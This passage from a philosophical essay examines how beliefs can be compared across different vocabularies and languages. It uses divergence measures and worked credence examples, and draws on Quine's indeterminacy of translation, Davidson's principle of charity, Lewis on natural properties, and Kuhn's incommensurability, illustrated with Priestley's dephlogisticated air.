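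But these measures ignore how similar the forecasts are. Ruth, Omar and Carla are each certain of a different forecast, so the total variation distance between any two of them is 1, the maximum, and Omar's forecast no longer counts as a near miss. To count it as one, we would need to say how far apart the kinds of day are, which would again require choosing whether to describe days in terms of rain or Minnesotan weather.

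### What happens when categories merge

Both measures also depend on how finely we divide the possibilities. Total variation equals half the sum of the absolute differences between the credences. Ines is 0.3 above Karl on hot, rainy days and 0.3 below him on hot, dry days. If we merge the two categories into "hot", we add these differences before taking the absolute value, and they cancel. Since |a + b| is never greater than |a| + |b|, merging categories can reduce the distance but never increase it.

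The Kullback–Leibler divergence behaves in the same way because it is the sum of two parts. One is the divergence between the credences in the merged categories. The other is the average divergence within those categories, weighted by the first person's credences. Neither part can be negative, and merging discards the second. When we merge the four kinds of day into hot and cold, the first part is 0, so we lose all 1.2 bits. When we merge them into Minnesotan and not Minnesotan, which is also two categories, we compare (0.8, 0.2) with (0.2, 0.8) and still get 1.2 bits.

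Not every formula has this property. The straight-line distance between Ines's and Karl's lists of credences is 0.6 over the four kinds of day, but it rises to about 0.85 when we merge those kinds into Minnesotan and not Minnesotan. A coarser vocabulary would then seem to create disagreement, which is a good reason not to use straight-line distance here.

So a comparison in a coarse vocabulary gives a minimum for the disagreement. The oil traders' credences in $60–90, a range both can express, differ by 0.35. In any richer language that preserved their existing credences, the total variation distance between them would be at least 0.35.

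A finer vocabulary isn't always better for comparing beliefs, because the extra distinctions can be irrelevant. Two people who agree exactly about the weather will look far apart if we also ask them who will win an election and they disagree about that. There may also be no finest vocabulary, so we need some reason to stop adding distinctions. The purpose of the comparison can provide one.

Suppose a wine grower knows that mildew spreads on hot, rainy days. Spraying costs €200 and prevents damage of €1,000. Without spraying, the expected damage is €400 on Ines's credences and €100 on Karl's, so the grower should spray if Ines is right but not if Karl is. An ice-cream seller who cares only about heat can rely on either of them. The grower's costs also determine which errors are serious, and they don't change if we call the weather Minnesotan. I know of nothing in the list of terms itself that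 stays fixed in this way, so appealing to costs seems a better answer to Miller than appealing to natural predicates, at least when there is a decision to make. A historian comparing two chemists from the past usually has no such decision, and would have to explain which differences matter and why.

### Different vocabularies, different starting credences

Vocabulary can affect what people believe, as well as how we measure the beliefs they already hold. In an example from Bas van Fraassen, all we know about a factory is that it makes cubes with sides of up to 2 cm. What is the probability that the next cube has a side of at most 1 cm?

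Suppose three people know only that a cube's side is between 0 and 2 cm long, and each estimates the probability that it is at most 1 cm. The first thinks in lengths, treats all lengths as equally likely, and answers 1/2. The second thinks in the area of a face, which ranges from 0 to 4 cm², and answers 1/4 because a 1 cm side gives a face of 1 cm². The third thinks in volumes, which range from 0 to 8 cm³, and answers 1/8. The three have the same evidence, can translate each other's statements exactly, and all treat equal ranges as equally likely, but they would accept very different bets on the cube.

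An interpreter who fills gaps in someone's beliefs faces the same choice. Spreading the dollar trader's credence evenly over prices from $70 to $80 puts half of it above $75. Spreading it evenly over the number of barrels that $1,000 buys puts about 47 per cent above $75. The difference is small here because the price range is narrow, but it is large in the cube factory example.

Some priors give the same answer whether we describe cubes by side, area or volume. If the sides are between 1 and 2 cm, for example, we can treat two ranges of sizes as equally likely when their endpoints have the same ratio, rather than the same difference. The probability of a side of at most 1.5 cm is then log 1.5/log 2, or about 0.58. But this method needs a smallest size above zero, because otherwise infinitely many equally likely ranges would have to share the probability. It also gives a different answer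 if we describe each cube by its side plus 1 cm.

Halpern and Koller, in *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*, investigate how much of this dependence on vocabulary we could eliminate. They begin with the maximum entropy rule, which selects the most evenly spread probabilities that fit what we know. If the only available term is "colourful" and we know nothing about an object, the rule gives a probability of 1/2 that it is colourful. If "colourful" means "red, blue or green" and each colour is a separate yes-or-no term, there are eight combinations. Only one contains no colour, so the probability becomes 7/8.

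Their second example starts from the information that half of all birds fly. With "bird" and "flies" as the basic terms, there are four combinations, each with a probability of 1/4, so an unknown thing has a probability of 1/2 of being a bird. With "bird" and "flying bird" as the basic terms, there are only three combinations, because nothing can be a flying bird without being a bird. Each has a probability of 1/3, so the probability that the thing is a bird is 2/3.

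Halpern and Koller prove that the problem extends beyond maximum entropy. If a rule's conclusions never depend on the representation, and we give it only facts that don't involve probabilities, it can do essentially no more than draw logical consequences. For the colourful object, it can conclude only that the probability is somewhere between 0 and 1. Such a rule also can't assume by default that two unrelated statements are independent.

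Halpern and Koller suggest a compromise, which is to require that a rule give the same answers under a limited class of changes. For example, we might require the answers to stay the same when we replace "colourful" with "red, blue or green", but not when we replace "red" with "sparrow". Someone still has to choose the class, and Halpern and Koller take this as support for the view that a choice of language carries a great deal of information. That seems plausible when people developed their terms to deal with the subject at hand. It seems less plausible when an inspector thinks in volumes because the order form has a box for volume.

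### Is one person's 0.7 the same as another's?

All of these comparisons assume that credences are numbers on a common scale. Economists and philosophers often infer the numbers from a person's preferences between gambles. If the preferences are orderly enough, exactly one set of probabilities represents the person as always preferring the gamble with the higher expected utility, where utility measures how much they value an outcome. In *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, Zynda (2000) points out that the same preferences fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability, if we change the rule for combining those degrees of belief with utilities.

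Zynda's alternative replaces each probability p with a number c = 9p + 1, so that beliefs run from 1 to 10. To value a gamble, we multiply each outcome's utility by its c, subtract that utility from the product, and add up the results. Suppose a gamble has a utility of 10 if it rains and 2 if it doesn't, and the probability of rain is 0.5. The ordinary expected utility is 5 + 1 = 6. On the new scale, the beliefs in rain and in no rain are both 5.5, and the gamble's value is (55 − 10) + (11 − 2) = 54. Every gamble's value is nine times its ordinary expected utility, so the person makes the same choices.

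People who put their beliefs on different numerical scales could be in different states of mind or just using different notation. The draft paper *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* compares the choice of scale to measuring length. We usually add the lengths of two planks laid end to end, but we could use a scale on which we multiply them if we also rewrote every physical law involving length. On this view, 9p + 1 and 10 to the power p are only different notations.

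The size of a disagreement is meaningful only once we have fixed the format for expressing credences. If we replace each credence p with 10 to the power p, 0.1 and 0.2 become about 1.26 and 1.58, while 0.8 and 0.9 become about 6.31 and 7.94. The two gaps were equal on the original scale, but now differ by a factor of about five. Philosophers have had a similar debate about the accuracy of credences. In *Accuracy, Language Dependence, and Joyce's Argument for Probabilism*, Fitelson applies a variant of Miller's argument to James Joyce's measure of how close credences are to the truth. A reply, *What Language Dependence Problem?*, objects that Fitelson relies on nonlinear transformations of credences, which Joyce's theory would not allow.

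Other alternatives do involve a different psychology. Suppose one person gives rain a credence of 0.5 and values each prize the same in any weather. Another gives rain a credence of 0.2, but values every prize 2.5 times as much when it rains and 0.625 times as much when it is dry. Since 0.2 × 2.5 and 0.8 × 0.625 both equal 0.5, the two will always choose the same gambles. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* classes this as a real difference in belief. A constructivist, who regards probabilities as just a way to summarise preferences, sees no such difference.

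Even with a fixed format, we need a reason to think that two people's numbers measure the same thing. Elliott, in *What is ‘Real’ in Interpersonal Comparisons of Confidence*, criticises an answer by the philosopher H. Orri Stefánsson. According to Stefánsson, the basic facts are how a person ranks propositions by confidence. He argues that if two rational people are equally confident of a tautology and equally confident of a contradiction, we can compare their confidence in any proposition in between by how far it falls below their confidence in the tautology.

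Elliott objects with a parody. We could measure mass and volume on scales from 0, for nothing, to 1, for the whole universe. If we then assumed that the universe has "as much mass as volume", it would follow that a stone with a millionth of the universe's mass has as much mass as a cloud with a millionth of the universe's volume has volume. This is nonsense, because putting two quantities on a scale from 0 to 1 doesn't make them comparable. Stefánsson's assumption about tautologies may well be true, but it is what needs explaining.

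Elliott's own proposal is to define confidence by its effect on the value of bets. Let Q be a prize, R a worse outcome, and G a gamble that pays Q if a statement is true and R otherwise. A person's confidence in the statement is

(u(G) − u(R)) / (u(Q) − u(R)),

where u is that person's utility. If Ruth values the prize at 30, the worse outcome at 10 and the gamble at 24, her confidence is 14/20 = 0.7. If Omar's values are 5, 1 and 3, his is 2/4 = 0.5. The units cancel, so we can compare the results without knowing whether Ruth enjoys prizes more than Omar does.

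This explains why 0.7 can mean the same for both of them, but only if the prize is equally good whether or not the statement is true, as Elliott assumes. Suppose the prize is an umbrella that Ruth would find useless on a dry day. She would then value an umbrella she receives only if it rains as much as one she receives for certain, and the formula would give her a confidence of 1 in rain even if she thinks rain is no more likely than dry weather. To correct the figure, we would need to know what she wants before working out what she believes. We would also need to know that Ruth and Omar mean the same thing by "rain", because otherwise they would be betting on different events.

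## Why evidence about a speaker leaves several translations standing

We normally assume that Ruth and Omar mean the same thing by "rain", because both speak English. In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) imagined a case where there is no shared language to support that assumption. A linguist meets a people no outsider has dealt with before. Their language is unrelated to any she knows, and she has no interpreter. She has to write a translation manual from what she can observe happening around the speakers and how they respond to it. Quine called this radical translation. He based his thesis that translation is indeterminate, with no fact to decide between rival manuals, on what she could and couldn't find out.

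### What the linguist can establish

A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a first guess. She can't learn much more by listening alone. Suppose the language has short sentences that mean "Animal", "White" and "Rabbit". A speaker volunteers only one of them at a time, so she never hears "Animal" when she hears "Rabbit", and can't tell that "Animal" would have been equally true. She has to ask questions, and to understand the answers she needs to recognise yes and no. Quine suggests that she repeat the speakers' remarks back to them. If they usually answer "Evet" rather than "Yok", then "Evet" probably means "yes".

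She can now ask "Gavagai?" in many situations and record the answers. Quine defines the affirmative stimulus meaning of a sentence, for a given speaker, as the class of stimulations that would prompt the speaker to assent to it. A stimulation is a short pattern of light reaching the eye, along with whatever reaches the other senses. It prompts assent only if it can change the answer from no to yes. The negative stimulus meaning is the class of stimulations that would prompt dissent, and the stimulus meaning is the pair of these classes. Quine used stimulations rather than rabbits in the definition because a good enough fake rabbit would prompt the same answer as a real one.

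If "Gavagai" and "Rabbit" have the same stimulus meaning, the linguist has matched them as whole sentences, but the match is rarely perfect. Quine imagines a local fly that helps people to recognise rabbits. Speakers who see the fly beside something half hidden in the grass assent to "Gavagai?", while the linguist, who has never heard of the fly, wouldn't assent to "Rabbit?". Quine argues that we have no general test to separate what the speakers learned in learning the word from what they learned about the animal, so we can't simply say that they mean what she means and know more about rabbits.

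A translator can still learn a lot from which sentences speakers accept and reject. A construction expresses "not" if it turns any short sentence that speakers accept into one they reject, and vice versa. It expresses "and" if they accept the compound exactly when they would accept both parts. Guerdjikova and colleagues build their languages from operations like these. Their model also needs implications between sentences of different languages, and stimulus meanings can supply some of these. If everything that prompts assent to a foreign sentence would also prompt assent to an English one, the first implies the second, at least approximately.

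We can also observe some differences between categories. Quine mentions islanders who reportedly speak of pelicans as their half-brothers. They accept one short sentence in the presence of either a half-brother or a pelican, and presumably have none as short for half-brothers alone. English speakers have a short expression for half-brothers alone, but not for half-brothers and pelicans together. We can describe this difference using stimulus meanings, without first choosing a translation manual.

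### Rabbits and rabbit parts

The linguist has matched "Gavagai" with "Rabbit" as sentences, but she doesn't yet know what the word "gavagai" refers to. It could refer to rabbits, undetached rabbit parts, brief stages in the lives of rabbits, or the single scattered object made up of all rabbits. Wherever there is a rabbit there is also a rabbit part and a rabbit stage, so she can't point to one without pointing to the others.

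The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes a test for whether "gavagai" refers to whole rabbits or to rabbit parts, and Quine's reason for thinking the test can't settle the question. A linguist points to a rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and asks whether this gavagai is the same as that one. The ear and the foot are different parts, so a "yes" would rule out rabbit parts if her question meant what she intended. But she had to translate "is the same as" before she could ask, and the expression she used might mean "is part of the same rabbit as". A speaker talking about rabbit parts would then also say "yes".

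Quine calls the linguist's guesses about words and grammar "analytical hypotheses". She cuts the sentences she has heard into recurring pieces, pairs the pieces with English words, and adds rules for combining them. Together, these hypotheses assign an English sentence to every sentence of the language, including infinitely many that she could never test directly. They have to fit the sentences she has already translated. As far as possible, they should also translate sentences that speakers accept under any stimulation into English sentences that English speakers accept under any stimulation.

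Linguists have other habits that narrow the choice of translation. For example, they prefer to interpret a short word as referring to a whole rabbit and a longer phrase as referring to a part of one. Quine accepts this as a working rule but denies that it is a discovery about the speakers.

### Changing what every word refers to

The difficulty of choosing between rival translations of "gavagai" comes from one word and some of the grammar around it. A more systematic version of the argument uses a proxy function, which replaces each object with another, one for one. Reynolds, in *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference*, describes this as Quine's favourite argument for the inscrutability of reference, the thesis that nothing determines which objects a speaker's words refer to.

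For example, in a world of three cities, the shifted interpretation reassigns each name to the next city and changes the predicates to match.

| Expression | Usual interpretation | Shifted interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Oslo" | Oslo | Cairo |
| "Cairo" | Cairo | Lima |
| "Lima" | Lima | Oslo |
| "is in the northern hemisphere" | true of Oslo and Cairo | true of Cairo and Lima |
| "is north of" | Oslo–Cairo, Oslo–Lima, Cairo–Lima | Cairo–Lima, Cairo–Oslo, Lima–Oslo |

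On the shifted interpretation, "Oslo is in the northern hemisphere" is true because "Oslo" refers to Cairo, one of the two cities that the shifted predicate is true of. "Lima is in the northern hemisphere" is still false because "Lima" refers to Oslo, which isn't one of them. "Cairo is north of Lima" is true because the pair Lima–Oslo is on the new list for "is north of". If we had moved the names but left the predicates alone, "Lima is in the northern hemisphere" would have become true, and anyone could have seen the mistake.

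This works for any number of objects. If π(x) is the object that replaces x, then a name that referred to a now refers to π(a), and a predicate that was true of the objects in a set F is now true of their replacements. Because π is one-to-one, π(a) is among those replacements exactly when a is in F. So every simple sentence keeps its truth value, and so does every sentence built from simple ones with "not", "and" and "every". With three objects, there are 3! = 6 such interpretations, including the usual one.

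The table only matches the world as it is, but we can replace its lists with a rule that works in every possible situation. Under this rule, the shifted predicate is true of a city if the city it replaces is in the northern hemisphere. "Oslo is in the northern hemisphere" then attributes to Cairo the property of replacing a northern city, and Cairo has that property in exactly the situations in which Oslo is northern. The philosopher Hilary Putnam used this kind of construction to reinterpret "a cat is on a mat". In the actual world, his "cat" refers to cherries and his "mat" to trees, yet the sentence keeps its truth value in every possible situation. Donald Davidson, a student of Quine's, gave a version in which "Rome" refers to an area 100 miles south of Rome and "is a city in Italy" is true of areas 100 miles south of Italian cities.

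This kind of non-uniqueness is almost harmless for comparing beliefs. Suppose a speaker gives probability 0.9 to a sentence that one translator renders as "Oslo has snow today" and another as "Cairo replaces a city that has snow today". The two English sentences are true in the same situations, so if we give 0.6 to the first, we should give 0.6 to the second, and the difference from the speaker is 0.3 with either translator. In Ann and Bo's case, the choice of translation did affect the comparison, because rotating the square paired Ann's statement about the number 2 with a different statement of Bo's, to which he gave a different probability.

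We can't compare the objects that people have beliefs about. Whether the speaker and we are both thinking of Oslo, or whether a people believes in rabbits or only in rabbit parts, depends on the interpretation we have adopted.

### When whole sentences come apart

Quine's thesis of the indeterminacy of translation is about whole sentences. Two translation manuals could fit everything speakers of both languages are disposed to say, yet give translations of the same sentence that aren't even roughly equivalent. Quine adds that one translation might be true and the other false, provided no stimulation would prompt anyone to assent to either.

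The following artificial example from geometry is adapted from Henri Poincaré. In some world, people measure large triangles with rods and light rays and find that the angles add up to more than 180 degrees. One theory is that space is curved and the rods keep their length. Another is that space is flat and a force stretches rods and bends light. With the right law for the force, both theories predict the same measurements. Now suppose a foreign people has 0.9 confidence in a sentence about space. One translation manual translates it as "space is curved". Another translates it as "space is flat" and adjusts its translations of the words for "length", "straight" and "force" to compensate.

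If we give 0.95 to "space is curved" and 0.05 to "space is flat", we differ from these people by 0.05 under the first manual and by 0.85 under the second. Whether we agree with them therefore depends on which manual we use.

One might object that the two theories are really one theory in different words. Quine finds this fair enough, apart from being too glib about "meaning", and says that the conflict is between parts considered without the wholes. On this view, we could still compare entire bodies of belief, for instance by the measurements they lead people to expect, but we couldn't go through them sentence by sentence and say where two people disagree.

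How much the evidence leaves open also depends on how far a sentence is from observation. Evidence can settle the translation of "It's raining." Quine's example at the other extreme is "Neutrinos lack mass" (physicists have since found that they have some). He expects that anyone translating this into the jungle language would have to coin words or distort old ones, and he denies that the English sentence has a neutral meaning for the translator to capture.

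### How strong is the case for sentences?

The argument about reference is a proof, as long as the only evidence is which sentences people accept and in which situations. Quine has no comparable proof for whole sentences and no actual example of rival translations. He explains the lack of an example by saying that linguists know each language through one tradition of translation, and that building a real rival would mean duplicating the whole enterprise. He thinks the small number of sentences a linguist can test is enough to show that the translation of the rest must remain open.

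Quine seems too quick to say there "can be no doubt" that complete rival translation manuals exist. A manual has to be finite and systematic, so changing the translation of one word alters every sentence that contains it. The translator then has to correct those sentences by changing other words, which alters still more sentences. Perhaps she can always find corrections that work, but Quine needed to show this.

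Quine later gave a second argument. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, suppose that theories A and B fit all possible observations equally well. A translator who believes A matches the speakers' observation sentences with her own. Because A and B have the same observation sentences, she can't tell from the match whether the speakers believe A or B. According to Quine, they don't definitely believe either, because there are no facts about correct translation beyond the match.

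The philosopher Robert Kirk objected that this last step is enough to establish indeterminacy without any mention of rival theories, and that rival theories won't produce it without this step. The argument also needs rival theories that conflict, and according to the encyclopedia, Quine later almost gave up the view that theories with the same observable consequences could contradict each other.

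Bostrom, in *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy*, concludes that the indeterminacy is a matter of degree and probably not very great. That is reasonable for most of what people say. The geometrical example works because all the adjustments can be made in the translation of a few technical terms, but words like "bread" and "Tuesday" occur in too many testable sentences to be reinterpreted this way.

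### Chomsky's objection

The linguist Noam Chomsky thought that Quine had found nothing special about translation, because every theory goes beyond the data. Physicists don't conclude from this that there are no facts about the world, so linguists needn't conclude that there are no facts about what people mean.

Quine replied that Chomsky had missed how the problem of translation differs from ordinary underdetermination, in which several theories of nature fit all the evidence. Quine argued that even after we settle on one of those theories, and so fix every physical fact, rival translation manuals will still fit equally well. The choice between them therefore can't be a choice between different facts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this to his physicalism. He held that if the physical facts don't settle a question about meaning, there is no fact about which answer is right.

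Much depends on which physical facts are relevant, and for Quine these are dispositions to speak. He allows that a bilingual may have a particular way of translating "in his nerves", but answers that another bilingual could translate differently while speaking each language exactly as the first does. This is a good answer if there is nothing more to meaning than how people use each language. But someone who thinks that the brain's language mechanism also helps determine meaning can say that the two bilinguals mean different things.

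Chomsky's objection doesn't rule out any manual that fits the behaviour. At most, it would let a linguist who rejects the rabbit-part manual as needlessly complicated call it false as well as inconvenient. The dispute matters for comparing beliefs because it is about whether there is a hidden answer to estimate, as there may be with Jane but not with the small child. If there is a correct manual that we don't know, we can be 70 per cent confident in the "curved" manual and 30 per cent confident in the "flat" one, which makes our expected difference from the foreign people 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.29. If Quine is right, there is no fact about which of the two manuals is correct, so that figure is meaningless.

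### An odd belief or an odd meaning

Davidson changed the linguist's task into what he called radical interpretation. His interpreter builds a theory that gives the conditions under which each of the speaker's sentences is true. For a German speaker, the theory should imply that "Es regnet" is true if and only if it is raining. The evidence is which sentences the speaker holds true and when. But people hold a sentence true partly because of what it means and partly because of what they believe, so the interpreter has two unknowns for each observation.

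The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Davidson's example of someone who often says "blue" where most people say "green", for instance about emeralds. We can take her to mean green by "blue" and be right about emeralds, or to mean blue and be wrong about them.

How far her beliefs differ from ours depends on which translation we choose. In an invented example, she gives a probability of 0.9 to "that emerald is blue", while we give 0.97 to its being green and 0.02 to its being blue. We differ by 0.07 if her word means green, and by 0.88 if it means blue. According to the encyclopedia, Davidson held that no fact about the world decides between the two readings, and that the interpreter need only choose one and use it consistently.

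In practice, more evidence often helps. If the speaker puts emeralds with grass and away from the sky when she sorts things by colour, an odd meaning is the better explanation. If she calls grass green and has only read about emeralds in a bad book, she more likely has a false belief. To resist this evidence, an interpreter would also have to reinterpret "sort by colour" or "green", and then look for further changes to compensate. Davidson may be right that someone could always do so, but the two readings are no longer equally plausible.

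### Charity and what it costs

The interpreter has to fix one of the two unknowns to get started. Davidson fixed belief with the principle of charity, the assumption that the speaker is rational and has beliefs more or less like ours. Neil Wilson had introduced the term in 1959 for the rule that a name should be taken to refer to whichever individual makes the most statements true. Quine used a similar maxim, that when a translation makes someone's remarks startlingly false, a bad translation is more likely than a very silly speaker.

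This is sensible advice, but it biases any comparison of beliefs because it builds agreement into the translation. Suppose one admissible reading of the emerald sentence puts us 0.07 apart from the speaker and the other puts us 0.88 apart. An interpreter who maximises agreement will report 0.07 whatever the speaker believes. If she does this for every sentence, her total is the least disagreement consistent with the evidence, so she can't cite it as evidence that the two peoples think alike. Quine saw this problem when he wrote that there is no telling how much of a translator's success comes from a real kinship of outlook and how much from ingenuity or luck, and he wasn't sure that the question even made sense.

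Charity can also hide the beliefs that would interest us most. Quine imagines a sentence that a whole community accepts so firmly that no experience would shake it, and a linguist who translates it as "All rabbits are men reincarnate". Quine would allow this bold departure from charity if avoiding it made the translation manual much more complicated. A linguist who never departed from charity would translate the sentence as some platitude and never learn of the doctrine. Quine is even stricter about logic. On his tests for "not" and "and", no people could be found to accept a sentence of the form "p and not p", because any such translation would count as a mistake.

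Davidson's version of charity is less restrictive because it aims to make speakers intelligible, which sometimes means attributing a false belief to them. Someone who sees a straight stick half under water for the first time and calls it bent is probably making a mistake anyone would make. But the interpreter has to use her own sense of what is reasonable to decide which mistakes are intelligible. Davidson later used charity to argue against the idea of radically different conceptual schemes.

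An interpreter could limit the bias by applying charity to only some sentences. For example, she could assume agreement about visible things such as rain and rabbits, use this to fix the meanings of as many words as possible, and keep those meanings when she turns to sentences about medicine or the dead. She could then find disagreement about these subjects, because she hasn't assumed agreement on them. The method fails for words that occur only in the second group of sentences, because the first group doesn't fix their meanings.

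### Evans on how words combine

Gareth Evans argued in 1975 that the way speakers combine words narrows down what the words can refer to. Suppose speakers have a word that we take to mean "white", and they accept "white gavagai" when a rabbit is white all over but not when a brown rabbit has a white tail. If "gavagai" referred to rabbit parts, they should also accept the phrase for the brown rabbit, because its tail is a white part.

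Someone who thinks the speakers are talking about rabbit parts can reply that the word we translate as "white" means "part of a white rabbit". But the speakers also use that word of huts, where it would have to mean "part of a white hut", and so on for every noun. "Part of anything white" fails too, because a brown rabbit's white tail is itself white, so every bit of the tail would qualify and the word would again apply to the brown rabbit. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Christopher Hookway and Mark Richard defend Quine by arguing that a more complicated alternative will always fit. The alternative may be strange, but they see nothing to prevent the speakers from believing in strange things.

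Even if Evans is right, his argument rules out only some of the rivals. It counts against rabbit parts, because a rabbit has many parts and they needn't share its colour. It probably also counts against rabbit stages once people start to talk about old rabbits, since no brief stage is old. But it doesn't rule out the shifted cities. Each city has exactly one replacement, and every predicate shifts with it, so counting, identity and combinations of words all stay the same. The remaining interpretations are therefore the ones that interfere least with comparing beliefs.

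### Lewis on rationality and natural properties

In 1974 David Lewis asked how all the physical facts about a person could together determine that person's beliefs, desires and meanings. He required an interpreter to attribute beliefs that are reasonable given the person's experience, along with desires that make sense of what the person does.

This counts against the odd-belief reading of "blue". Suppose the woman with the emerald wants a stone to match a green dress, looks at several, and buys the emerald. If she believed it was blue, her choice would make no sense, unless she also had an unusual idea of what matches a green dress. But an interpreter can always attribute that idea to her. Odd desires can compensate for odd beliefs, as in the case of the two gamblers who chose the same bets with credences of 0.5 and 0.2 in rain. So the constraint helps only if it also limits which desires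 we may attribute, which requires a view about what people normally want.

Rationality doesn't rule out the shifted cities either. "Oslo has snow today" is true in the same situations on both interpretations, so it gives people the same reasons to pack a coat. Lewis was at first prepared to accept some indeterminacy in what single words refer to, but he was much less willing to accept it in beliefs, desires and whole sentences. He thought a proof that the known constraints allowed two perfect solutions differing in those would only show that we hadn't found all the constraints. He was expressing confidence, but it is no less well supported than Quine's certainty that the rivals exist.

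Lewis later added a preference for interpretations on which predicates refer to natural properties. Being in the northern hemisphere is more natural than replacing a city in the northern hemisphere, so this preference would rule out the shifted interpretation. It would also rule out one on which a speaker's word for green means "grue". Putnam objected that a statement about natural properties is just more theory, and that a permutation can reinterpret the word "natural" along with the rest. Lewis answered that he was asking for the words to refer to properties that really are natural, whatever anyone says about them, not for that statement to come out true.

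I think Lewis has the stronger argument, but it depends on there being natural properties and on our having some idea of which they are. The forecasters' dispute over "rainy" and "Minnesotan" already raised that difficulty. His constraint also helps little where neither of two divisions is more natural than the other. Price steps of $10 are no more natural than steps of 100 yuan, and it is hard to see why the English word "brother" would mark a more natural division than the Javanese word for "younger sibling".

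## Terms of old theories with no single modern counterpart

In the history of science, one way of dividing the world often looks more natural than another. Oxygen, for example, is a real substance, unlike phlogiston, which many eighteenth-century chemists believed a body gave off when it burned. But knowing this doesn't give a historian a modern word for each of those chemists' terms.

The historian Thomas Kuhn and the philosopher Paul Feyerabend called such theories "incommensurable" in 1962, borrowing the word from mathematics. The diagonal of a square is incommensurable with its side because no unit of length, however small, goes into both a whole number of times. We can still compare the two lengths as precisely as we like, and Kuhn complained that readers had taken him to mean that rival theories couldn't be compared at all.

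Kuhn at first applied the word "incommensurability" to differences in method and perception as well as in concepts. In *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability* (1983), he set out a narrower, purely linguistic version, which is the one that matters for comparing beliefs. Sankey (1993), in *Kuhn's Changing Concept of Incommensurability*, considers the narrowing a real change of position, while McDowell (2025) argues that Kuhn's thesis was local from the start.

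### Clusters of terms

In Kuhn's later account of incommensurability, most words mean the same in both theories, and only a small group of terms defined through one another is hard to translate. His example is "phlogiston", "principle" and "element". A principle was a constituent that gave a substance its properties, and phlogiston was the principle that made things flammable. A translator who wants a modern equivalent for "phlogiston" therefore needs one for "principle" too, and modern chemistry has neither.

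As Sankey points out, a change of meaning isn't enough to prevent translation. If chemists swapped the words "acid" and "alkali", we could translate their papers by swapping them back. When no single word matches an old term, a phrase can translate it. Translation fails only if the later theory cannot define the old term at all.

Kuhn explains how this can happen with a rule against overlapping kinds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* describes the rule as saying that no two kind terms in a theory may apply to the same thing unless one kind includes the other. "Dog" and "animal" can apply to the same thing because every dog is an animal, but "dog" and "cat" cannot. Ptolemy's astronomy counts the Sun as a planet and leaves out the Earth, while Copernicus's does the reverse. Both count Mars, so the two kinds overlap, but neither includes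 the other. If we added Ptolemy's kind to modern astronomy, we would expect Mars to circle the Earth as a planet in Ptolemy's sense and the Sun as a planet in the modern sense.

The ban hinders translation less than it seems to. We can list Ptolemy's seven planets (the Sun, the Moon, Mercury, Venus, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn) and use the list as a label without expecting its members to behave alike. If a Ptolemaic astronomer has a credence of 0.9 that "a planet will pass that star tonight", we can compare it with our own credence that one of the seven will pass it. The joint state space that Guerdjikova and colleagues describe allows this kind of overlap. The list matches his use of "planet" for the bodies he knows, but it may not match it for possibilities he can imagine, such as an eighth wandering body, because it omits his reason for grouping the seven together.

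Kuhn argues in *Dubbing and Redubbing* that "H₂O" can't translate "water" as chemists used the word in 1750, because they treated being liquid as essential to water, while "H₂O" also covers ice and steam. He accepts that "liquid H₂O" picks out nearly the same samples, so a historian can translate "there is water in the flask" without much loss. "Water is an element" is harder to translate, because "element" was one of the related terms whose meanings changed.

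### Learning a language without translating it

Kuhn thought that we could understand old theories, just as a speaker of one language could, with enough effort, understand anything that people say in another. But she would do this by learning the other language, and might still be unable to translate it into her own. In his view, Quine's linguist is really a language learner. Quine concluded that she would have too many translations to choose from (a failure of uniqueness, in Hadamard's terms), whereas Kuhn thought that she would often have none (a failure of existence).

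Kuhn describes how students learn the Newtonian terms "force", "mass" and "weight" almost entirely without definitions. They see examples, such as a stretched spring or a block of ice sliding on glass, and hear laws that already contain the new words. A student may learn "mass" through the second law of motion, that force equals mass times acceleration, and then meet the law of gravity as a discovery. Another may learn it through the law of gravity and then meet the second law as a discovery.

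Both students apply the words to the same things and accept the same laws, so the difference is normally invisible. It appears when the theory can't explain something, such as an irregularity in the Moon's orbit. According to Kuhn, the first student can then revise the law of gravity but not the second law, which is part of what she means by "mass". The other student can revise only the second law, because the law of gravity is part of what "mass" means to that student.

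In an invented example, one student gives credence 1 to the second law and 0.98 to the law of gravity, and another gives 0.98 and 1. They differ by only 0.02 on each law. Both then learn that at least one of the laws is false. The first student keeps credence 1 in the second law and drops to 0 on gravity, while the other does the reverse, so they differ by 1 on each law. A comparison made before they learned this would have found almost no difference between them, even though they had learned the laws' terms in ways that committed them to opposite revisions.

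Real students usually learn from a mixture of examples and would not be so rigid. Kuhn separates the two routes completely only to make the point clear.

### Priestley's dephlogisticated air

In the 1770s Joseph Priestley heated a red powder called calx of mercury by focusing sunlight on it. Chemists held that a metal consisted of its calx and phlogiston, so they normally recovered the metal by heating the calx with charcoal, which they thought was rich in phlogiston. Priestley used no charcoal and got mercury anyway, along with a gas in which candles burned unusually well. He took the gas to be air without phlogiston, which could therefore absorb more phlogiston from a flame, and he called it "dephlogisticated air". A modern chemist describes the reaction as

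2HgO → 2Hg + O₂

and calls the gas oxygen.

Two standard theories of reference disagree about whether Priestley's term "dephlogisticated air" referred to oxygen, and both answers have problems. On one theory, a term refers to whatever fits its description. Priestley's term then referred to nothing, because there is no phlogiston for air to lose, and it follows that he said nothing true about a gas he had made and studied. The other theory holds that a term refers to whatever caused people to introduce it, so his term always referred to oxygen. Hao, in *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms*, reports the usual complaint that this theory makes reference too easy and can't explain how a term could fail to refer.

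The philosopher Philip Kitcher proposed in 1978 that what such a term refers to depends on the occasion of its use. On his account, a term has a reference potential, which is the set of ways in which a speaker's use of it can be connected to something in the world. Priestley could use "dephlogisticated air" for the gas in his apparatus, which was oxygen, or for whatever fits the description "air without phlogiston", which nothing does. His report that a candle burned brightly in dephlogisticated air was true because he was referring to the gas in front of him, but the term referred to nothing when he used it to explain what remains after air gives up its phlogiston.

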